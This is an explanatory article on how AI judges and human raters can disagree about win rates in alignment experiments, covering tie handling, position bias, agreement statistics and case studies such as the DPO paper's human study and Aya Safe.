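# When AI judges and human raters disagree about which aligned model is better

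## What is a win rate, and who decides the winner?

A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that one AI model wins against another. Researchers use it to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on requests that have no answer key, like writing a travel post or explaining inflation to a child. Two models answer the same request, and a judge picks the better answer. The judge may be a person (a human rater) or another language model prompted to do the same job (an AI judge). Human raters and AI judges sometimes pick different winners, and then whether an experiment succeeded depends on which judge the researchers rely on.

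Alignment research relies on such comparisons largely because of preference tuning, in which developers collect comparisons between answers and train a model to produce more answers like the winners. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model to give any answer a numerical score, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model directly on the comparisons. Both methods aim to produce answers that people prefer, so the natural test is to have people compare the answers.

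Exam-style tests can miss this sort of improvement. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, trained LLaMA-7B, a raw text-prediction model, on about 3,000 good conversations. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, crept from 35.2 to 37.3, while the mark out of ten that GPT-4 gave its answers to open questions rose from 2.74 to 5.95. (This was training on examples, not preference tuning, but the measurement problem is the same.)

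### From one prompt to a win rate

One question in the same study was about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, each answered it, and the researchers asked GPT-4 which answer was better. GPT-4 picked GPT-3.5's answer when it came first and Vicuna's when the order was reversed, and both times gave greater detail as a reason.

This is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it stands. One remedy is to put the answers in random order. The bias then helps each model about equally often and cancels out in the average, though any single verdict may still be wrong. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark in which an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model, uses this method. A more cautious remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and award a win only when the same answer wins twice, counting a split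 verdict as a tie. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer would produce a win rate near 50% with random ordering, but only ties when every pair is judged in both orders.

How often swapping the order of two answers changes the verdict depends on the judge and on how similar the answers are. To make the test hard, Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 twice on each question and asked judges to compare the two answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65.0% of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2% and Claude-v1 23.8%. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, its consistency rose to 98.8%. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five newer models judged 4,000 pairs of answers to real users' requests. Their verdicts matched in both orders on 78.5% to 89.4% of pairs, depending on the judge. The two tests differ too much to show a trend.

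Researchers also have to decide how to count ties. Suppose a tuned model is compared with its predecessor on 100 prompts and wins 30, loses 20 and ties 50. If each tie counts as half a win, the win rate is 55%. If the researchers drop the ties, it is 30 out of 50, or 60%. They can also report ties separately, as 30 wins, 50 ties and 20 losses, but a hurried reader may then take 30% for the win rate and conclude that the tuned model lost. The same model is ahead whether ties are dropped or counted as half a win, but dropping them makes its lead look bigger, and much bigger if ties are common.

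Comparisons often end in a tie. At one stage of filtering votes from 2025, Han and Kim had 92,488 votes, of which about 27% favoured neither answer. They excluded those votes, but counted the AI judges' own ties as half a win for each side. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives win rates over non-tied comparisons only. AlpacaEval's original judge normally has to pick a side, and each model gets half a preference only if the two answers are identical. In the second version, the developers replaced the either-or verdict with a fraction computed from the judge's own probabilities. What a tie means is also disputed. In ratings built from many comparisons, a draw usually changes both models' scores, but Tang, Zhang and colleagues question this convention in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025).

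A win rate also needs a named opponent. GPT-4's 95.3% on an early AlpacaEval leaderboard is a win rate against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The second version uses GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent, so the same percentage there would be far more impressive.

### The judges and their instructions

An AI judge works from a written prompt. Zheng and colleagues told their judge to choose the assistant that better followed the user's instructions and answered the question, and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They also told it to ignore the answers' order and length, explain itself briefly and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. Han and Kim simply asked which response better served the user's request.

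Reward models get no such instructions, so their standard for a good answer comes from the comparisons their developers trained them on. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for testing judges, a reward model scores each answer separately and the answer with the higher score wins.

Human raters differ from one another at least as much. AlpacaEval used crowd workers, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk at $21 an hour, to say which of two answers they preferred. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities, and called them experts. These experts saw nearly the same instructions as GPT-4, with an added request to use the tie button sparingly. They could skip up to five questions, and for some questions, such as mathematics, they could look at a reference solution.

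The largest group of raters votes on Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types any prompt and reads answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can then vote for either answer, call a tie or reject both as bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the models' names afterwards, and only votes cast before then count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked raters to choose between two answers rather than score them because it is hard to hold so many people to one grading standard. LMSYS, the research group that started the site in April 2023, gathered 4,700 votes in about a week. By mid-2026 Arena counted more than 82 million.

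### Measuring agreement

Verdict-level agreement is how often judge and human choose the same answer on single comparisons. If they match on 7 comparisons out of 10, it is 70%. That number can flatter a judge, because two raters who both lean heavily towards one model will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the judge and the human agree on 70 of 100 comparisons, with no ties. If each picks model A half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40. If each picks model A 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and the same 70% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.06.

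System-level agreement is about whole models: how closely does the judge's ranking of them match the human one? To build a ranking from many pairwise results, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model one strength score $s$ and sets

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Suppose A beats B in 75% of comparisons, and B beats C just as often. Odds of three to one correspond to a gap of about 1.10 in strength, so if C has strength 0, B has 1.10 and A has 2.20. The formula then predicts that A would beat C at odds of nine to one, or 90% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. This makes it useful on Arena, where no one could collect enough votes on every possible pairing. However, a single score per model can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. LMSYS began with Elo ratings, the chess system that updates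 after every game, but Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley–Terry because it suits statistical estimation better. The ranking code that LMArena later published also fits a Bradley–Terry model.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If people rank four models W, X, Y, Z and the judge ranks them W, Y, X, Z, five of the six pairs match and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A single swap lowers tau this much because there are so few models.

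### Why AI judges became standard

Human verdicts are slow and expensive. AlpacaEval's developers paid about $300 for 1,000 human judgments, which they estimated took a little over ten hours of work. Their GPT-4 judge made 1,000 judgments in 24 minutes for $13.60. LMSYS (2024) put the cost of evaluating one model with AI-judged benchmarks at $10 to $25, and listed the cost of Arena's human votes only as "Very High". Prices are now even lower. In Han and Kim's study, having five judges compare every pair in both orders cost about $157.

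Inexpensive AI verdicts are of little use unless they are related to human ones, and a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues persuaded many researchers that they are. The team wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered all of them, ranging from LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, to GPT-4. Each of the 58 human raters judged at least 20 questions, producing about 3,000 votes in total, and GPT-4 judged every pair of answers in both orders. Zheng and colleagues then measured how likely two raters were to agree on a randomly chosen question.

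| MT-Bench, 2023 | GPT-4 and a human | Two humans | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part, ties dropped | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| First part, ties kept | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Second part, ties dropped | 85% | 82% | 50% |
| Second part, ties kept | 66% | 67% | 33% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. On a sample of 3,000 Arena votes, agreement was similar, at 87% without ties and 64% with them. The pattern was much the same in AlpacaEval's tests with crowd workers, where a single worker matched the majority of three others 65.7% of the time and the GPT-4 judge matched the human majority 69.2% of the time.

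The widely cited 85% leaves out every comparison in which either side called a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped, about a third of the total. Exceeding the 81% agreement between humans also doesn't make GPT-4 a better rater than a person. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, yet a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues point this out, and treat the agreement between individual raters and the human majority, 90% on the first part without ties, as the ceiling for any judge.

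The choice of models matters more for alignment experiments. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two models were closely matched and nearly 100% of the time when they were badly mismatched. The models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many of the pairs were mismatched. A researcher who compares a model before and after preference tuning is usually comparing models of similar quality, so the 70% figure is probably the better guide.

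AlpacaEval's developers recommended the benchmark for quick checks during development but advised against using it in place of human evaluation for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model.

### Three readings of a disagreement

When an AI judge and human raters name different winners, the judge may have made a mistake. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a shopper buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. One model answered $115 and the other $295. As the judge, GPT-4 declared $295 correct, although it got $280 when the researchers gave it the problem alone.

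The human raters may also be wrong. AlpacaEval's developers warn that crowd workers often favour style over factual accuracy, and some MT-Bench raters were willing to change their votes after reading GPT-4's reasons.

The judge and the voters may also be applying different criteria. The MT-Bench prompt listed depth and level of detail among the factors GPT-4 should consider. Arena voters get no such list, and may only want a quick answer to a work question. If the judge favors the thorough model and the voters favor the brief one, the thorough model's win rates of 60% from the judge and 45% from the voters can both be correct, and collecting more votes will not remove the difference.

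## How can a judge agree with people on most pairs and still pick a different winner?

Agreement counts how many verdicts match. A win rate also depends on which model gains from the verdicts that don't match. Suppose a human and an AI judge compare models A and B on the same prompts, with no ties. Every comparison then falls into one of four cells, written here as shares of the total:

| | Judge chooses A | Judge chooses B |
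|---|---|---|
| Human chooses A | *a* | *b* |
| Human chooses B | *c* | *d* |

The human gives A a win rate of *a* + *b*, and the judge gives it *a* + *c*. The difference is

$$(a + b) - (a + c) = b - c$$

A's win rate with the human minus its win rate with the judge equals the share of comparisons in which only the human prefers A, minus the share in which only the judge does. Comparisons on which they agree don't affect the difference.

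Agreement is *a* + *d*, so it determines the total disagreement, *b* + *c*, but not how that total splits between *b* and *c*. At 80% agreement, the judge and people disagree on 20% of comparisons. Their win rates are identical if those disagreements split evenly, and differ by 20 points if they all go one way. A model that wins 60% of the time with people could therefore win anywhere from 40% to 80% with the judge.

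Even a very accurate judge can pick the wrong winner if its errors favour one system. *Favi-Score* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an automatic metric that disagrees with human raters only 10% of the time, but always in favour of the same system. If people prefer B to A by 52 to 48, switching ten of those hundred verdicts from B to A puts A ahead by 58 to 42.

Turning a loss into a win changes a model's lead (its wins minus its losses) by two, while turning a tie into a win changes it by one. Von Däniken and colleagues divide the total change in the lead by the number of errors. This gives a score between −2 and 2, where 0 means the errors cancel out. In one of their examples, people's verdicts on 300 comparisons split into 100 wins, 100 ties and 100 losses. A metric that turns ten losses into wins creates a lead of 20. A metric with twice as many errors, ten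 in each direction, leaves the lead at zero, which matches people's overall result. If each tie counts as half a win, the difference between the metric's win rate and people's is half the change in the lead divided by the number of comparisons.

A system's lead can also grow because the judge records fewer ties than people do. In a machine translation contest that von Däniken and colleagues reanalysed, people preferred the system Online-W to a rival in 24.1% of cases and the rival in 18.6%. COMET-22, an automatic translation metric, scored Online-W higher in 57.5% of cases and the rival higher in 42.2%. The lead nearly tripled, mostly because people called ties more than half the time and COMET-22 almost never produced one. Without the ties, Online-W's win rate is 56% with people and 58% with COMET-22.

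### The human study in the DPO paper

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, includes a small human study in which the judge and the raters picked different winners. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries. They checked GPT-4's judgments against those of volunteers, who were Stanford students, recent graduates and visitors, mostly in computer science.

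Every comparison had the same opponent, a model trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF. It ran at temperature 0, so it always picked its most likely next word. The researchers compared it with a model that had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training on example summaries), the DPO model, and the same PPO model at temperature 1, where its output is more random and much worse.

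The researchers gave GPT-4 two prompts. In the simple one, they asked which summary better covered the most important points of the post. In the concise one, they added that the summary should leave out unimportant details, and that "A good summary is both precise and concise." The volunteers saw the simple question. They could answer that they couldn't tell, but did so only about 1% of the time, and the researchers dropped those judgments.

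| Against PPO at temperature 0 | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Human win rate | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| GPT-4 win rate, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-4 win rate, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Human agreement with GPT-4, simple | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Human agreement with GPT-4, concise | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between two humans | 65% | not measured | 87% |

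Human volunteers preferred DPO to PPO. GPT-4 with the simple prompt preferred PPO, although it agreed with the volunteers more often than they agreed with each other.

Rafailov and colleagues didn't publish the four cells, but we can recover them from three of their percentages, assuming that all three cover the same judgments. Humans chose DPO in 58% of judgments and GPT-4 did in 47%, so *b* − *c* = 11 points. They agreed in 70%, so *b* + *c* = 30 points. Adding the two equations gives 2*b* = 41. So only the human chose DPO in 20.5% of judgments, more than twice the 9.5% in which only GPT-4 did. Both chose DPO in 37.5%, and neither did in 32.5%.

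Could that imbalance be luck? Because the human and GPT-4 judged the same summaries, the right test is a paired one, which looks only at the disagreements (statisticians call it McNemar's test). Out of 272 judgments, about 56 went to DPO with the human alone and about 26 with GPT-4 alone. If the true win rates were equal, each of those 82 disagreements would be a coin toss, and we'd expect 41 on each side, give or take a standard error of about 4.5. The actual count is 15 above that, so

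$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{56 - 26}{\sqrt{82}} \approx 3.3$$

where *b* and *c* are now counts. A *z* beyond 2 or so in either direction comes up by chance about one time in twenty, and 3.3 about one time in a thousand. Rounding in the published percentages could put the true figure anywhere from 3.0 to 3.6. Treating the 58% and the 47% as two unrelated polls would give only 2.6, because that calculation ignores the fact that both sides read the same summaries.

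The test assumes that the 272 judgments are independent, but they aren't. The researchers assigned two volunteers to each DPO comparison, so most of GPT-4's verdicts count twice. In the worst case, where the second volunteer adds no information, *z* falls to about 2.3. Each volunteer judged 25 comparisons, so the DPO column probably reflects the tastes of eleven people. The gap is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than a *z* of 3.3 suggests.

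The evidence for the reversal itself is also weak, because GPT-4's 47% is only one standard error below 50%. GPT-4 may have had no preference between the two models. There is better evidence that GPT-4 with the simple prompt rated DPO lower than people did.

The same calculation works for every column and both prompts:

| Method and prompt | Only the human chose the method | Only GPT-4 chose it | Gap | *z* |
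|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, simple | 20.5% | 9.5% | 11 points | 3.3 |
| DPO, concise | 18.5% | 14.5% | 4 points | 1.1 |
| SFT, simple | 19.5% | 3.5% | 16 points | 3.7 |
| SFT, concise | 16% | 5% | 11 points | 2.7 |
| PPO at temperature 1, simple | 9% | 5% | 4 points | 1.5 |
| PPO at temperature 1, concise | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 1.8 |

For DPO, the judge agreed with people slightly less often with the concise prompt than with the simple one (67% against 70%). Yet with the concise prompt it picked the same winner as people did and came much closer to the human win rate, because its disagreements, though more frequent, were split almost evenly between the two models. A researcher who selected a prompt on agreement alone would have chosen the worse one here.

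The largest gap, 16 points, is in the SFT column. People gave SFT 43% and GPT-4 gave it 27%, but both figures are below 50%, so PPO won either way. The 11-point gap in the DPO column changed the winner because the human result was close to even.

Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 with the simple prompt preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. They used the concise prompt for their main summarization results, in which DPO beat human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. That was reasonable, since the concise prompt came closer to the human win rate for both DPO and SFT. But they chose the prompt using the same judgments they used to validate it, so the 4-point gap between GPT-4's and people's win rates for DPO may be slightly too small. The choice also helped DPO, their own method, though the concise prompt still gave it a lower win rate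 than people did.

### Random errors and systematic errors

A judge may depart from people at random, for instance by misreading an answer now and then, or systematically, by leaning towards one model's answers. The two kinds of error affect a win rate very differently. Suppose the judge reverses the human verdict with probability *e*, whichever model the human chose. If people give A a win rate of $w_H$, the judge will on average give it

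$$w_J = w_H(1 - e) + (1 - w_H)e = 0.5 + (1 - 2e)(w_H - 0.5)$$

As long as *e* is below one half, $w_J$ is on the same side of 50% as $w_H$, but closer to it. With a human win rate of 58% and 30% random errors, the judge's win rate would be about 53%. Random errors therefore can't change the winner if there are enough comparisons.

Random errors make the winner harder to find. If the true win rate is 58%, a judge that makes no errors needs about 100 verdicts to have a 95% chance of naming the right winner, and a judge with 30% random errors needs about 660. AI verdicts are so cheap that collecting the extra ones is often worthwhile. But more verdicts don't correct a systematic error; they only make the estimate of the wrong win rate more precise.

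GPT-4 disagreed with the volunteers on 30% of the DPO judgments. Random errors at that rate would have given DPO a win rate near 53%, but GPT-4 gave it 47%. It disagreed with about 35% of the human judgments that favoured DPO and about 23% of those that favoured PPO. These rates differ by about 2.3 standard errors if the judgments are independent, and by as little as 1.6 if they aren't. These figures alone are only suggestive evidence of a systematic error. The prompt's effect strengthens that evidence, because the win rate GPT-4 gave DPO moved by seven points when the researchers changed a few words about conciseness.

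Human votes also contain random errors, which pull a win rate towards 50%. So a judge whose win rates are more extreme than people's may be making fewer random errors. This could explain why GPT-4 gave SFT only 27% when people gave it 43%. It can't explain the DPO result, where the two win rates are on opposite sides of 50%, because random errors should move a win rate towards 50% but not past it.

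### Why rankings can survive poor verdicts

Averaging partly explains why a judge with mediocre verdicts can still rank models well. The other reason is that its disagreements with people tend to occur on close comparisons, where they affect the ranking least.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, derive this from the Bradley–Terry model. If A is stronger than B by Δ, A is $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely to win as B. Reversing a verdict therefore changes the log-likelihood, which measures how well the strength scores fit the data, by Δ. When the gap is 0.1, A should win 52.5% of the time, so a verdict for B is hardly surprising. When the gap is 2.2, A should win 90% of the time, and changing the verdict from A to B lowers the log-likelihood by 22 times as much. Agreement rates instead weight every comparison equally.

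They then simulated judges that all chose the human's winner exactly 60% of the time and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. When the errors were spread evenly, the judge's ranking matched the human one fairly well. The match got sharply worse as more of the errors fell on pairs of models far apart in strength.

Brocai and Becker also tested six small models on 200 school reading passages, which teachers had compared for difficulty, and on 200 student essays with human grades. On the reading passages, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs. The figure was 9% for the quarter of pairs closest in difficulty and 46% for the quarter furthest apart. GPT-5.4-nano was consistent on 78% of pairs, yet the two models' rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma's inconsistent verdicts all favoured whichever text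 came first, so they cancelled out when the order was swapped, and its verdicts on the easy pairs were enough to sort the passages roughly. Across all six models and both datasets, consistency on the furthest pairs strongly predicted ranking quality (a correlation of 0.90), while overall consistency predicted it too weakly to rule out chance. These correlations rest on only twelve data points, from school texts instead of chatbot answers.

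The evidence on chatbots is similar. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) had 48 judges score answers from 63 models to 500 difficult prompts, then compared each judge's ranking of the models with Arena's ranking on similar prompts. Eight judges were reward models, and the other 40 were ten language models, each prompted in four ways. The best judge reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, meaning it put about 91% of model pairs in the same order as people did. Some reward models with only 8 billion parameters did nearly as well as GPT-4o.

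Gera and colleagues compared their results with RewardBench, a benchmark that scores judges on individual pairs of answers, and found that judges with higher RewardBench scores did not always rank models better. The prompts differed somewhat, and some reward models may have been tuned to do well on RewardBench. Their explanation is that a ranking depends on how a judge's errors are spread across models as well as on how many it makes. This draws on theory by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*.

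They measured that spread directly. For each model, they took the judge's win rate minus the human win rate and averaged it over all of the model's opponents. This is the gap identity with the sign reversed. Most judges strongly favoured a model called Athene-70B and often ranked it first. People ranked GPT-4-0613, an older GPT-4, 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38. Judges with more uneven biases tended to produce worse rankings (a correlation of −0.56).

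Many judges also exaggerated differences between models. When people preferred the stronger model about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B often preferred it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues call this decisiveness and found that more decisive judges ranked models better (a correlation of 0.55). They couldn't tell whether the cause was noise in the human votes or the judges' shortcuts for recognising strong models. But a decisive judge makes a modest improvement look large, which is a problem for anyone reporting a win rate, even when the judge ranks the models perfectly.

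Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, had twelve judges rank 18 models and compared the results with Arena's human ranking. Over the whole set, GPT-4 Turbo's ranking had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the human one, though with one set of prompts, Llama-2-7B's had a slightly negative correlation. They then compared only models with similar Arena ratings, leaving out pairs that the human votes couldn't separate, and almost every judge did much worse. For GPT-4o on AlpacaEval's prompts, tau fell by about 0.25 on pairs whose ratings differed by roughly 40 points, so about one more pair in eight came out in the wrong order. On Arena's scale, a 40-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 56%.

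Gao and colleagues also checked whether accuracy on single verdicts could identify the best judge for ranking models. They used the same prompts, answers and human votes to score each judge on its single verdicts and on the ranking those verdicts produced. The two scores put the judges in substantially different orders.

These findings are reassuring for leaderboards but much less reassuring for alignment experiments. A leaderboard with models of very different strengths contains many easy pairs, and a few swaps between neighbours hardly matter. Preference tuning experiments consist mostly of close pairs, and Brocai and Becker accept that these matter more when the models are of similar quality. Gao and colleagues note that developers widely use AI judges for such comparisons.

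The DPO study has the same problem on a smaller scale. People ranked its four methods, from best to worst, as DPO, PPO at temperature 0, SFT and PPO at temperature 1. GPT-4 with the simple prompt put PPO at temperature 0 above DPO and kept the rest in order, for a tau of 0.67. DPO against PPO was the paper's most important comparison.

The same thing happens with Arena votes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that uncorrected verdicts biased models' win rates and could change their order. When Han and Kim compared five judges with Arena voters, the judges' rankings varied widely in quality. With only nine models, tau alone could not distinguish a biased judge from one that made random errors.

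### When the sample is too small

Two unbiased sources can also pick different winners by chance. Suppose model A truly wins 55% of comparisons, and a human panel and an AI judge each evaluate a separate random sample of 100 prompts, with no ties on individual prompts. Each has about a 13% chance of ranking A below B and about a 5% chance of an even split. The chance that they pick different winners is about 22%, and it falls to about 4% with 400 prompts each.

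If the judge and the human raters evaluate the same answers, as in the DPO study, some of the chance variation in the sample affects both, so they contradict each other less often. They can still both be wrong about which model is better in general, because the sampled prompts may happen to suit one model.

A study needs about 780 judgments to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 55% win rate from an even match at the usual 5% significance level. The DPO study had between 122 and 272 judgments per comparison, which is enough to detect a large difference but not a small one.

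Pairs of models with a clearer difference need far fewer votes. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of human votes for 23 pairs in which one model won at least 60% of the time. They counted a sample size as sufficient if at least 95% of the samples had the same winner as the full set of votes. Twenty-five votes were enough for 15 of the pairs, while seven pairs needed 50 and one needed 100.

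## In which published alignment experiments did the two verdicts differ?

In several alignment experiments, people and an AI judge evaluated the same models. One is the DPO study, where volunteers preferred DPO and GPT-4 preferred PPO. *QLoRA* (2023), *AlpacaFarm* (2023), *Llama 2* (2023) and *KTO* (2024) also include both human and automatic evaluations. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) reports both for a multilingual chatbot, and *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann, 2024) reports both for twelve combinations of model and language. *TencentLLMEval* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2023) is not an alignment experiment, because it tested existing chatbots, but it shows that people and an AI judge can rank models the same way even when their agreement on single verdicts is low.

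| Study | Comparison | Human raters | AI judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AlpacaFarm* | Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples v 52,000 | 44.3% v 40.7% | 36.7% v 39.2% | Reversed winner |
| *AlpacaFarm* | PPO v the model it started from | 43% v 44% | 46.8% v 36.7% | Reversed winner |
| Doostmohammadi and colleagues | GPT-SW3 v LLaMA2-13B, relevance out of 100 | 79 v 73 | 70 v 80 | Reversed winner |
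| *QLoRA* | Guanaco-7B among eight chatbots | 3rd | 8th | Reordered ranking |
| *KTO* | KTO v DPO | 72.9% v 62.1% | 65.2% v 60.0% | Changed margin |
| *Llama 2* | Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT | 52% | over 60% | Changed margin |
| Üstün and colleagues | Aya against two older models | 84.5% | 88% | Changed margin |
| Üstün and colleagues | Aya against Aya Safe | 54% | 56% | Changed margin, slightly |
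| Xie and colleagues | GPT-4, ChatGPT and ChatGLM-6B | Same order | Same order | None |

The AI judge was GPT-4 in every study except AlpacaFarm, which used 13 simulated raters made by prompting several OpenAI models in different ways. The Aya figures and the human figure for Llama 2 count each tie as half a win.

### Aya and its safer version

The company Cohere and its collaborators trained the chatbot Aya to follow instructions in 101 languages. Aya had no safety training and gave harmful answers to about 90% of the harmful requests in a test set. The researchers then trained a second version, Aya Safe, with added examples of refusals. Human annotators checked its answers in three languages and found that 4% to 11% were harmful.

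The researchers also tested whether the safety training had made the model worse at ordinary requests. They gave both versions 200 ordinary prompts in each of seven languages. Professional annotators compared the answers, usually with one annotator per prompt, and so did GPT-4.

| Language | Humans chose Aya | GPT-4 chose Aya | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| English | 44.0% | 55.5% | 64.0% |
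| French | 43.5% | 54.5% | 58.5% |
| Hindi | 25.0% | 56.0% | 38.9% |
| Russian | 35.5% | 50.5% | 63.0% |
| Serbian | 32.5% | 49.5% | 48.0% |
| Spanish | 38.5% | 51.5% | 57.5% |

These percentages count only outright wins, so comparing them with 50% does not establish that people preferred Aya Safe in every language or that GPT-4 preferred plain Aya in six of the seven.

In Hindi, people preferred Aya on 25% of prompts and Aya Safe on 16%, and called a tie on the other 59%. GPT-4 also preferred Aya in Hindi. Aya's human win rate there is 54.5% if ties count as half a win. Its nine-point lead is only about two standard errors, because there were just 200 prompts. In English, people also preferred Aya overall if they called ties on more than 12% of prompts, and their average tie rate across languages was three times that.

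Üstün and colleagues attribute the low agreement mainly to ties, and their averages support this. People chose Aya 36% of the time, Aya Safe 28%, and neither 36%. GPT-4 chose Aya 50% of the time, Aya Safe 38%, and neither 12%. GPT-4 therefore chose Aya outright 14 points more often than people did, but the gap falls to two points if each tie counts as half a win (56% and 54%), and to less than one if ties are dropped. The seven GPT-4 figures in the table average 52.6%, not 50%, probably because the published average includes languages that no human rated. Using 52.6% would leave a gap closer to five points than two when ties count as half a win, but ties would still explain most of the difference.

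The difference in tie rates doesn't explain all the disagreement on single prompts. If GPT-4 called ties in Hindi at its average rate of 12%, people called so many more that the two could have agreed on at most 53% of prompts. They actually agreed on 38.9%.

The instructions may have contributed to the difference in ties. The researchers asked annotators to use ties sparingly, but gave them separate buttons for "both good" and "both bad". They told GPT-4 that its goal was to select the "preferred (least wrong) output", which could have encouraged it to pick a winner even when both answers were bad.

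Human verdicts also varied between annotators. When a second person judged 100 of the English prompts, Aya's outright win rate was 53%, close to GPT-4's figure and nine points above the original human figure. In Serbian, the two human win rates were almost identical (33.0% and 32.5%), even though the annotators agreed on only 57% of prompts.

The researchers concluded that Aya Safe had lost a little quality in exchange for a large reduction in harm. Both judges' verdicts support that conclusion once the ties are counted.

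### Same winner, different margin

Üstün and colleagues also compared Aya with mT0, an older model tuned on 46 languages, and with mT0x, a version they extended to 101. People chose Aya 77% of the time against each, while GPT-4 chose it 87% and 86% of the time. People again declared more ties, 15% compared with GPT-4's 3%. Counting each tie as half a win raises Aya's win rate to about 84.5% with people and 88% with GPT-4, so ties account for more than half of this gap between the judges as well.

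Some of the remaining gap comes from errors that human annotators penalized more than GPT-4 did. Aya's Russian answers sometimes contained severe grammar mistakes or invented facts, and annotators then preferred the shorter mT0x answer or called a tie. Aya's win rate in Russian was 66% with human annotators and 89% with GPT-4. One annotator's strictness may have contributed to this difference, since a second annotator, who judged 100 of the Russian prompts, gave Aya 79%. Aya's Spanish lists had a stray phrase after each number, which annotators disliked and GPT-4 apparently did not penalize. The researchers also suspected that GPT-4 favored longer answers, since Aya's averaged 310 characters and mT0's only 49.

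In the KTO study, people saw a larger improvement than GPT-4 did. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) is a form of preference tuning that needs only answers labelled good or bad, not comparisons between answers. The researchers used each method to tune Mistral-7B, a small open model, on OpenAssistant, a collection of crowd-sourced conversations. Each tuned model's answers were then judged against those that ordinary supervised fine-tuning would have used as examples, with human raters making 214 comparisons per model.

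KTO beat DPO by 10.8 points when people judged and by 5.2 points when GPT-4 did. *KTO* offers a theoretical explanation for the wider human margin. Two scoring rules can predict the same preferences between pairs of answers and still disagree about how much a person values each answer. DPO is trained to fit the preferences, so it may fit them well without producing the answers people value most, whereas KTO optimizes for that value directly.

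This could explain why people like KTO's answers, but GPT-4 judged answers from the same two models, so it explains people's wider margin only if GPT-4 is less sensitive than people to whatever KTO improves. The difference in margins may also be due to chance. If the samples are independent, the standard error is about 4.5 points for the human lead and 3.1 for GPT-4's, so the 5.6-point difference between the leads is only about one standard error of that difference. The study is better evidence that people and GPT-4 agree on the winner than that they disagree on the margin.

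The gap for Llama 2-Chat, a chatbot that Meta released in 2023, is harder to interpret. Meta's researchers compared its answers with ChatGPT's after successive rounds of RLHF, using three kinds of judge. The most favourable was Meta's own reward model, which had also supplied the scores for training. The researchers warned that it might be biased towards Llama 2-Chat, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. They therefore also had GPT-4 judge the answers, shown in random order. Its verdicts were less favourable but still gave the latest version a win rate above 60%.

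Human raters saw almost no difference between ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2-Chat, which has 70 billion parameters. Three people rated each pair of answers on a seven-point scale, over about 4,000 prompts. Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%, for a win rate of 52% if ties count as half a win. Meta described the two models as on a par.

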